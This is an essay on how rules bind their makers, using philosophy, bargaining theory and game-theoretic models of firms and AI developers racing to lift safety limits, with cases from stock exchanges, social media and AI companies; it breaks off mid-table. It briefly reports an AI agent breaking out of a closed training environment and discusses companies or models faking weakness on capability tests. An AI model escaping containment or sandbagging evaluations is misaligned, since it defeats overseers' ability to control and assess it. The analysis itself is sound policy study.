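Parliaments face the same problem whenever they try to settle something for good. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described two kinds of unlimited power a parliament might have. A parliament with "continuing" omnipotence can do anything at any time, except bind later parliaments. One with "self-embracing" omnipotence can bind them, but gives up part of its power by doing so. Hobbes assumed the continuing kind, but logic alone does not determine which kind a given parliament has.

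The traditional view in Britain is that Parliament cannot bind its successors. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, the government normally needed the votes of two-thirds of all MPs to hold an early election. In autumn 2019 it tried three times to get them and failed. Parliament then took three days to pass a short act that set the election for 12 December and needed only an ordinary majority. The two-thirds rule had still delayed the election. In the first vote, on 4 September, MPs backed an early election by 298 to 56, and if an ordinary majority had been enough, the government could have had its election in October.

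A stricter rule survived a challenge in New South Wales. In 1929 the Australian state passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the upper house of its parliament or to repeal the law itself. After an election, a new majority passed bills to do both without a referendum. The courts stopped them, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal, agreed. The legislature had bound its successors, but the judges could rely on an act of a higher legislature, the British Parliament, that obliged the state's legislature to follow the procedures in its own laws.

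Even when people can bind their successors, doing so may be unfair to them. Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and thought a constitution should expire with the generation that made it. A retiring head who could fix the cap forever would restrain a tyrannical successor, but also a careful one who had good reason to change it.

### The house buyer's bet

The economist Thomas Schelling believed that people bind themselves all the time, often to gain an advantage over someone else. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

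In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer can't bluff. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

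Schelling then points out a weakness in this arrangement. The seller can tell the third person that if the bet stands, the house will sell for $16,000 and the third person will collect nothing. A modest payment should then persuade that person to cancel the bet. The bet has moved the negotiation to the third person, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or less willing to give way.

The agency's head could make a similar bet by signing a contract to pay the database company $1 million if the agency ever raises the cap. But the head and the company could agree to cancel the contract, and the head would be risking public money in any case. Schelling suggests betting with many people, since buying them all off might cost too much, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

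In some of his other examples, a negotiator is bound without any bet. A company's agent may have authority to pay at most $16,000, while the directors who could raise the figure cannot meet for several months. American negotiators can hold firm if the law fixes their position and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change it. In both cases somebody can lift the limit, but not in time to affect the negotiation.

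Schelling's buyer binds himself because he gains by it, but a head who plans an unlawful order gains nothing from a firm cap. An honest head might want one to reassure claimants or to win the legislature's approval for using agents at all. The cap's firmness would then matter most under the next head.

### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When the song begins, he orders them to untie him, and they refuse. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He required that self-binding set something in motion in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. By this standard, a head who vows never to raise the cap binds himself only if he also takes some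 outward step, such as giving the only password to an outside auditor.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a lecture at Oxford, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since their captain gives both the first order and the one that contradicts it. They know because Ulysses told them in advance to ignore the second. An operator can give AI agents a similar instruction. If they are configured to refuse any request to exceed 5,000 a day, they may refuse the head in June just as they would have in May. But the head can also rewrite the configuration, which Ulysses could not do to his crew's memory, and the agents will then have no other first order to follow.

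Spinoza, quoted in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000), says that kings have tried to bind themselves in the same way. They told their judges to apply the established laws even against the king's later commands. A minister who refused an unlawful command was then obeying the king's permanent decrees.

By the time he wrote this second book, Elster had come to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding. In its *Preface and Acknowledgments* he credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that political actors only want to bind others, never themselves. Elster finds this overstated, but more accurate than the idea that people write constitutions mainly to restrain themselves. He notes that even Ulysses restrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. He also came to doubt that constitutions necessarily bind at all, because a society, unlike a person, usually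 has nothing outside itself to which it can hand control.

The first of these doubts undermines the comparison with Ulysses but not the cap itself, so claimants have little reason to mind it. They don't need the head to bind himself, and would be better off if a legislature bound him. A legislature that imposes a cap on the head is binding someone else, and Hobbes's argument doesn't apply because the head cannot repeal the legislature's act.

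The second doubt is more serious, because it arises again when the legislature wants to repeal its own act. *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation from York University in Toronto, argues that both doubts rest on confusions about what commitment is. One of Elster's own examples from 1979 supports this. A smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up can still smoke, but not without sarcastic comments. His announcement has removed the option of smoking unremarked and made smoking less appealing. A limit on AI agents could work the same way if nobody could lift it quietly.

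### Able but not entitled

Hobbes's sovereign is entitled to repeal any law. The head of a benefits agency may be able to enter a higher cap that the system accepts without being entitled to raise it, perhaps because a statute reserves that decision for a minister. Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a similar line, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*. He accepted the maxim that commitments to oneself do not bind, and concluded that the sovereign people cannot owe itself obligations. But a single citizen can owe duties to the sovereign, because he is only a part of it. Like that citizen, the agency head can owe duties to the sovereign.

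A law against raising the cap without authority helps even if a head who is ready to break the law on benefits would break it too, because a breach of it is much easier to recognise. Lawyers might argue for months about whether 100,000 cancellations were lawful, but the system's log could show in a minute that the head had raised the cap without authority. A technician who doesn't feel able to judge whether the cancellations are lawful can still tell that the head isn't allowed to raise the cap, and can refuse to type in the number.

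But if the technician complies, the missing entitlement gives claimants no extra time, because the agents finish within the hour and any penalty for the head comes later.

### Thirty days' notice

Suppose the agency head may raise the cap only after publishing a notice and waiting 30 days, but keeps the power to lift it. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that a person can take on an obligation to someone else and still keep the power to release herself from it. A published cap with a notice rule fits that description well, since the agency owes claimants the cap until the notice period ends.

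Without the notice rule, the head raises the cap on Monday morning and the agents cancel all 100,000 claims before the judge rules at the end of the tenth working day, so the ruling saves none of them. With the rule, a head who publishes the notice on Monday has to wait 22 working days, until Wednesday of the fifth week, to raise the cap. If the agents start at once under the old cap, they have cancelled 50,000 claims when the judge rules, and the other 50,000 survive, which is the protection the cap was meant to provide.

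A notice period has to give the people who are meant to use it enough time to act. If the rule required only a week's notice, the agents would cancel 25,000 claims in the first five working days. On the following Monday the head would raise the cap, and the agents would cancel the other 75,000 in about 45 minutes, so the judge would again save nobody.

A notice period longer than the agents need to complete the order adds nothing. At 5,000 claims a day, they finish this order in 20 working days, so 60 days' notice is no better than 30. For an order covering 500,000 claims, 60 days would be better. Suppose the court needed six weeks, or 30 working days, to act. Under 30 days' notice, the agents would cancel 110,000 claims before the cap went up and the rest that same day, so the court would save none. Under 60 days' notice, it would save 350,000.

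The head could also publish the notice, wait 30 days, and then give the order. A court might refuse to hear a case before the order because no claimant would have been harmed yet. The notice would then help only if people read it and questioned it. A journalist or an opposition politician might ask why an agency that normally cancels 200 claims a day wants to be able to cancel 100,000. Schelling points out that people can stake their reputation on a position only if others can see both the position and the outcome, so the notice should state the new cap, and the agency should publish its daily totals afterwards.

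An agency head who is willing to wait can get around the notice requirement more effectively by raising the cap months before giving an unlawful order. For example, the agency might truthfully give notice in January that it needs a higher cap to clear a backlog. Nobody objects, the cap goes up, and nobody lowers it again. When the head gives the unlawful order in June, the higher cap is already in place, so no notice is required. To prevent this, every increase should expire on a fixed date, and the old cap should then return unless the head gives notice again.

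Hobbes's argument also applies to the notice rule. If the head adopted the rule by a simple decision, the head can withdraw it the same way and raise the cap five minutes later. The drafters in New South Wales anticipated this problem, so they wrote their law to protect itself as well. If the head must give 30 days' notice before changing the notice rule, that prevents the problem, as long as a court or a technical lock enforces the requirement.

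The rule can also cost money. Suppose the agency discovers 40,000 fraudulent claims, each of which costs $20 per working day. Without a cap, the agents could stop them all on the first day. At 5,000 a day they need eight days, and the agency pays out an extra $2.8 million. Giving notice to lift the cap doesn't help, since the agents will finish long before the notice period ends. An exception for emergencies would save most of the money, but if the head decides what counts as an emergency, the head will probably use the exception for unlawful orders too.

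### Someone else's consent

Someone else could decide about emergencies, such as an independent inspector who must approve any immediate increase in the cap. Hobbes's argument would then no longer apply to the head, because he could not free himself whenever he liked. The agency would still avoid the $2.8 million if the inspector were available in time to approve the increase.

How much this is worth depends on the inspector. Suppose she refuses seven out of ten unlawful requests. If the rule requires three such inspectors to agree, and they decide independently, an unlawful request succeeds 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³) instead of 30 percent. But if each inspector also wrongly refuses one in ten proper requests, the three block about 27 percent of those. If two of them follow the third, unlawful requests again succeed 30 percent of the time.

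Having to ask an inspector makes a practical difference even if she always says yes, because the head has to tell her what he wants and she becomes a witness. This is true whoever is right in a dispute between Muñoz and Schaab about a similar case, in which someone has promised to pick up a friend from the airport but knows the friend will happily release him if he asks. Muñoz thinks that the promise then gives no reason to drive to the airport, only a reason not to break it without asking. Schaab disagrees, because the duty ends only if the person who promised actually asks beforehand.

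General Xu's superiors replaced him when he refused, which shows the weakness of relying on another person's consent. Hobbes wrote in the same chapter of *Leviathan* that if anyone else has the right to dissolve a parliament, that person also has a right to control it. Similarly, a head who can dismiss the inspector controls her decisions, even if he never overrules one. Her consent restrains him only if he cannot dismiss her or choose her successor, and if an empty post counts as a refusal.

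The inspector also needs a reason to refuse. Schelling's third person gives up the bet for a modest sum because they gain nothing by holding out. A database company that charges for every transaction would be a poor choice of inspector, since it makes money whenever the cap goes up.

The second step of the argument is therefore true of all the power-holders together, because some group of people could agree to lift any given cap, but it need not be true of the one person who has a reason to lift it. The head of a benefits agency is fairly easy to restrain, because a legislature, a court and an inspector can all be independent of the agency. A president who appoints the agency head, the inspector and the judges is much harder to restrain, and can wait out a notice period that nobody else dares to use.

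## Why competition favours lifting a limit

People who can lift a limit may not want to. The agency head wants to lift one to carry out an unlawful order, but most people who run AI agents have no such plan. The third step of the argument is that competition gives them a motive anyway. A benefits agency has no competitors, so this claim is easier to test on the firms that sell agents to it.

### Ten firms and a shared harm

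Suppose ten firms sell claims-processing agents to public agencies, and each firm caps how fast its agents work. A firm that lifts its cap wins $5 million of extra business because its agents clear backlogs sooner. The faster agents also make more mistakes that nobody catches in time. The resulting scandals make agencies reluctant to buy such products from any firm, which costs the industry $20 million, or $2 million per firm.

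A firm that lifts its cap alone gains $5 million of business and bears $2 million of the harm, so it ends up $3 million ahead. The other nine lose $2 million each, and each can see that it would also be $3 million better off if it lifted its own cap. But if all ten lift their caps, each firm bears $2 million of harm from every lifted cap, or $20 million in total, and ends up $15 million worse off than if they had all kept their caps. Even then, no firm wants to restore its cap alone, because it would give up $5 million of business to avoid $2 million of harm.

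In general, if there are N firms, and each gains g by lifting its limit and causes harm h that all of them share equally, a firm lifts when

g > h/N

Lifting the limits leaves the firms worse off as a group whenever g is less than h. With g at $5 million and h at $20 million, the firms still lift their limits if there are more than four of them. If there are only two, each bears $10 million of the harm it causes, so lifting would leave it $5 million worse off, and neither lifts.

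In the model, the extra business comes from new customers. If firms take it from one another instead, each still has the same reason to lift the limit, but the gains cancel out once all have lifted it, and each of the ten firms ends up $20 million worse off.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Claimants who wrongly lose their benefits bear much of the harm in practice, and they own no share of the firms. This makes lifting a limit more attractive to the firms, even in a market with only two of them.

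| Share of harm borne by outsiders | Cost to a firm of lifting its own cap | Does it lift? | Result for each firm if both lift | Loss to outsiders if both lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | No | −$15 million | None |
| 60% | $4 million | Yes | −$3 million | $24 million |
| 80% | $2 million | Yes | +$1 million | $32 million |

When outsiders bear 60 percent, both firms would be better off with a rule against lifting the limit, so they might ask for one. At 80 percent, they profit when both lift it and would probably lobby against such a rule. The claimants' loss is larger, but they have no say in the decision unless a legislature or court gives them one.

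A single firm with no competitors would also lift the limit at 80 percent, since it would gain $5 million and bear only $4 million of the harm. The benefits agency is in a similar position because claimants bear nearly all the harm of a hasty cancellation, so even a small budget saving could persuade an honest head to raise the cap.

### Growth without bad motives

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets can produce the same result even when firms don't calculate what they would gain. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Eventually, only travellers on that road are still driving, although none of them chose it for the petrol. Similarly, firms that happen to do what is profitable survive and grow, and others copy them.

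Suppose two firms split a market equally. One caps its agents out of caution, and the other never thought of adding a cap. Suppose also that the cap makes the cautious firm's sales shrink by 2 percent a month relative to its rival's. After two years, its sales are 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent, of its rival's, and the market is split about 38 to 62. After five years the split is about 23 to 77, so agents without a cap do most of the work even though neither firm has lifted a cap.

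The 2 percent is an illustration, and a cap that agents rarely reach would have a much smaller effect. The calculation also leaves out accidents, which can favour the cautious firm. If working without a cap carried a 3 percent chance each month of a scandal that closed the firm, fewer than half of such firms would last two years. If the chance were 1 percent a year, about 98 in 100 would last that long, gaining customers in the meantime. Selection therefore discourages frequent, visible mistakes much more than rare disasters, which may be what the limit was meant to prevent.

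### How many rivals, and what they know

Firms in the simple model either keep a limit or lift it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets rivals choose how careful to be. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

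A setting called enmity fixes how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
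| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when the teams have no information. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the reduction makes a disaster more likely only if that team wins, and its chance of winning is one half with two teams and one fifth with five. As with h/N, each team bears less of the risk it creates as the number of rivals grows.

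Knowing about capabilities makes the competition more dangerous because teams can tell when recklessness would give them an advantage. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by skimping on safety. If every team's capabilities are public, a team with a narrow lead has to cut its own safety to stay ahead of the runner-up.

Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. When μ is 10, capability matters far more than skimping on safety. If teams then know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the risk can also be lower if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

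These results come from a single race in which the teams have no agreement. When rivals are trying to keep an agreement, secrecy can be harmful because no firm can tell whether the others are complying. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that see one another's internal progress only after a delay, as happens when a company uses a new model privately before releasing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms facing a common risk of disaster and found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

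Letting firms check one another's limits on agents, without learning how good those agents are, would probably help most to keep the limits in place. A firm that can see that its rivals still have their limits has less reason to fear falling behind, whereas a firm that learns only that a rival is about to overtake it has more reason to lift its own.

### When a firm keeps its limit

Competition does not always reward lifting a limit. In the market with ten firms, a firm that lifts its cap gains $3 million, so it will keep the cap if lifting it brings an added cost of more than that.

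Customers can do this by paying for the limit. If agencies spend over $3 million more with a supplier whose agents have a cap, the supplier does better financially by keeping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he also says that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

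This account comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from a reputation for safety, and he gives no figures for how often rivals followed through. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. The mechanism also depends on people being able to see the practice. A recruit can read a published safety policy, but neither recruits nor customers can easily tell whether a supplier has raised an internal cap.

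Liability can deter firms that have no goodwill. Suppose a court might make the firm that lifted its cap pay the whole $20 million. The firm would then risk ending up $15 million behind for a $3 million gain, so a greater than one-in-six chance of having to pay would deter it. But a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying. If it has only $4 million to lose, the chance has to exceed three in seven. A disaster that costs more than any firm's assets is hard to deter this way.

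A dominant firm may keep a limit that ten competitors would all lift, because it would bear the harm that would otherwise fall on its rivals. It loses this reason to keep the limit if most of the harm falls on outsiders. Dominance also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. If one firm supplied every agency's agents, claimants everywhere would depend on its decision about the cap.

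A common rule can stop firms competing over limits without removing any competitors. If all ten firms have to keep their caps, each avoids the $15 million loss. But each could still gain $3 million by secretly lifting its cap, so the rule needs inspectors and penalties. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to be above $12 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

Companies can't always agree on such a rule by themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. In a later essay, he proposes speed limits in legislation.

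### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan tries to estimate how much a common rule would achieve among the companies developing the most advanced AI. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. It gains from reaching the end point first but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds.

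In Gan's main case, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1 percent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent.

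These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose the speed the scenario assumes. The model therefore cannot show that real companies would race that fast. Gan uses it to estimate which incentive matters more. The contest to be first explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the incentives can be removed. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 44 percent.

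In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the common pace if each published its research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan accepts that real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the audits could lower the risk, but that each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

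### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

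The reason for the proposed shared rules is that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, as in the model with ten firms. But a company can hold back on its own for a while. In September, after an agent had broken out of a closed training environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, which it said it did "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

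Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Both measure a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. The developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for things like solving problems and writing working code.

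Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, is that the score is easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. It would give up almost nothing by doing this and would stay under the limit.

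Kaplan also objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Finally, he objects that under such a limit companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

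Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but others have made some of the same points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the scores but notes that they leave out everything after pretraining. He also notes that companies are hard to compare because their data and their ways of splitting up text differ. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years separate them. A cap set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 could have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

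Even honest companies would keep advancing under a cap on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

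A company that worsens its score on purpose or shifts its effort to reinforcement learning is bypassing the limit, in the sense used for the benefits agency. The common rule was supposed to remove the reward for moving ahead of the others, but a company that can easily bypass it still gets that reward. Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to fake weakness on all of these, although it could still train a model to do badly on tests.

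### Why nobody could race to abolish sleep

Ten firms that employ clerks face no such pressure to remove the clerks' need for sleep. No firm can remove it, so none gains by trying or fears that a rival will do it first. The limit also slows every firm's growth about equally, so it gives none of them a selective advantage.

Firms did compete over how close to the limit they could push people. British textile mills worked women and teenagers for such long hours that in 1847 Parliament limited their workday to ten hours, the kind of common rule the ten firms need. But even the harshest mill owner had to let workers sleep, so a firm could gain at most a few more hours a day.

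That changes when AI agents can do the job. Processing 100,000 files costs $800,000 with clerks and $5,000 with agents, so a firm saves $795,000 by bypassing its clerks. It has to weigh that saving against its share of any harm that follows. Firms no longer have to pay for work at the clerks' pace, and one that keeps its clerks out of caution now needs customers who will pay up to 160 times as much per file.

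## Designed frictions that were lifted and others that were kept

Stock traders can send an order to an exchange that delays it or to one that doesn't, so exchanges offer a fairly direct test of whether customers will choose friction. From 2017 to 2019, two American exchanges, IEX and NYSE American, delayed orders by 350 microseconds. IEX introduced the delay first and still uses it, while NYSE American removed its version after a little over two years.

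### Two exchanges with the same delay

IEX built its delay to stop a practice called latency arbitrage. Suppose buyers on every exchange are offering $10.00 for a share, and the price on one exchange drops to $9.99. In the fraction of a second before offers on the other exchanges update, a trader with very fast connections can sell those buyers shares now worth $9.99 for $10.00. Investors lose more than $5 billion a year this way, according to the court ruling reported in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026).

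At IEX, the fast trader's order first travels through a coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it. IEX explains in *The Speed Bump* that it receives its competitors' prices without this delay, so it can correct its own prices before the order arrives. It also uses a formula to detect signs that a price is about to move, such as other exchanges changing their quotes one after another. When it detects them, IEX automatically moves some customers' orders to a slightly safer price, usually a cent away.

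IEX won approval as a national exchange in June 2016. Exchanges that had objected to its application were soon planning their own delays, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opposed IEX, and in the summer of 2017 its smaller sister exchange, NYSE American, introduced a 350-microsecond delay.

NYSE American delayed messages to and from its member firms, but not the public price feed or data from other exchanges. The exchange described the delay as extra latency, which it would monitor and adjust whenever the delay drifted from the target. The delay therefore seems more like a software setting than a fixed length of cable.

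On 1 November 2019 the company announced that it would remove the delay. NYSE (2019) wrote that "the promise of the speed bump has proven greater than its reality" and published figures for the stocks listed on NYSE American.

| | January to June 2017, before the delay | August 2017 to October 2019, with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between buying and selling prices | 2.08% | 2.92% |
| Average number of shares on offer at the exchange's best prices | 2,762 | 1,197 |
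| Part of the day when the exchange matched the best price anywhere | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Exchange's share of trading in these stocks | 12.1% | 11.5% |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American exchanges, published the exchange's formal request as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019). In it, NYSE American gave two commercial reasons for removing the delay. The delay had not attracted any company to list its shares there, and it had not led traders to send more orders. The exchange also blamed the delay for the worse prices.

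The figures don't establish that the delay made prices worse. That same summer, NYSE American replaced its floor-based trading with a fully automated system and dropped several order types to accommodate the delay. Any of these changes could have widened the gap between buying and selling prices. NYSE apparently thought the automation had done some harm too, because it announced in the same statement that human market makers would return to the floor.

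Removing the delay was much quicker than introducing it. In 2017 the SEC approved the delay 96 days after publishing the proposal. NYSE American filed its request to remove it on 4 November 2019 and planned to switch it off on 18 November. The SEC let that request take effect without a separate approval.

IEX kept its 350-microsecond delay when it moved its main data centre in 2024, although the move was an easy opportunity to drop it. To keep the delay the same, IEX lengthened its coil of fibre from 38 miles to 44. Light takes about 7.9 microseconds to travel a mile of fibre, so the coil's contribution rose from about 300 microseconds to nearly the full 350.

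Customers still use IEX despite the delay. IEX reported that it handled 5.6 percent of all trading on American exchanges in the first half of 2025 and 8.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. These shares can't be compared with NYSE American's 11.5 percent, which covers only the stocks listed there. The delay has powerful opponents, though. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trading firm, asked a court to overturn the SEC's approval of a new IEX options exchange that uses the same delay. Markets Media reported in 2026 that Citadel Securities had lost.

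Competition worked against NYSE American's delay but apparently did no harm to IEX's. NYSE American had hoped its delay would attract business, and dropped it when the business didn't come. IEX has built several of its order types around its delay, so lifting it would damage its own products. The coil is also harder to alter than a software setting, but that can't be the main reason it survived, since IEX went to the trouble of extending it.

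IEX's example gives only limited reassurance to the claimants of a benefits agency. The investors its delay protects are IEX customers, or use brokers who are, so they can reward the exchange by sending it more orders. But a claimant can't move her claim to an agency that cancels benefits more slowly.

### Twitter's quote prompt

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button. The button had previously opened a menu that offered a plain retweet or a retweet with a comment. After the change, it went straight to a box for adding a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Users could leave the box empty and retweet as before, but Engadget reported that many didn't realise this.

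Twitter (2020) reported that with the prompt in place, retweets fell by 23 percent, quote tweets rose by 26 percent, and the two combined fell by 20 percent. These rounded figures imply that out of every 100 shares before the change, about 94 were retweets and 6 were quote tweets. Afterwards, there were about 72 retweets and 8 quote tweets for every 100 earlier shares. The prompt clearly stopped many more retweets than it turned into quote tweets.

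In mid-November the company said that the change had slowed the spread of misleading information because people were sharing less of everything. It kept the prompt while it studied the effects. On 16 December it withdrew the prompt, saying that it had not led to the more thoughtful sharing the company had hoped for. Of the additional quote tweets, 45 percent were a single word and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters. By these figures, the prompt produced about one comment of 25 characters or more for every 200 shares made before the change.

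This explanation is believable and doesn't involve competition, since a company may drop a friction that fails to do its job whether or not it has rivals. But Twitter had described two benefits of the prompt, and only the added context had failed to appear. Its December explanation didn't mention the other benefit, that the prompt had slowed misleading posts. By then the election was over, and Twitter, which sells advertising, had a clear commercial reason to want back the fifth of its sharing that it had lost.

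Twitter lifted another election measure even though it seemed to work. The company had stopped recommending trending topics to users unless its staff had added a description or a representative article. User reports about these topics dropped significantly, but Twitter ended the requirement in November because people were seeing fewer trends and finding the list less relevant.

Even so, Twitter didn't say that it was losing users to a competitor. A social network with no competitors would also want people to share more and see more trends. These cases show that a friction can make its owner lose money or popularity, which is part of the argument about competition, but they don't show that competition led the owners to lift frictions.

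### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook's parent company, has kept a similar friction. In July 2018, after rumours spread on the service had led to mob killings in India, it stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats at a time. It applied the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it tightened the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded through a chain of five or more people.

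WhatsApp said the limit of five had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25 percent. A few weeks after the stricter rule, it said the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 percent. Neither figure separates false rumours from jokes, prayers and genuine health advice. Users can get around the limits fairly easily by forwarding a message to five chats and then to five more, or by copying the text into a new message, which doesn't count as forwarded.

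Weak competition could explain why the limits survived. People use WhatsApp because their relatives and colleagues do, and by early 2020 it had more than two billion users. Someone who disliked the limits could install Telegram, which had no comparable rule, but would have had to persuade their contacts to switch too. Keeping or lifting the limits would therefore have made little difference to how many people used WhatsApp.

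But Twitter's users also stayed for the people they followed, and Twitter dropped its prompt after about two months. Twitter sold advertising next to the posts people shared, whereas WhatsApp earned almost nothing from forwarded messages because its private chats carried no advertising. WhatsApp was also under pressure from the government of India, its largest market. And because WhatsApp couldn't read its users' encrypted messages, it couldn't remove false ones as Twitter could, and had few alternatives to slowing all forwarding. The small loss of revenue and the political pressure explain WhatsApp's limits at least as well as weak competition does.

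### Anthropic's promise to pause

Neither NYSE nor Twitter said that competitors had forced it to act. Anthropic came much closer to saying so when it dropped a promise to stop developing more powerful AI models under certain conditions.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) matched levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each level required. If its ability to build models outran its ability to protect them, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling". It added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

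Anthropic could always change its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. By then a footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

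The company replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. It published the new version the day it took effect, so outsiders had no notice period in which to object.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
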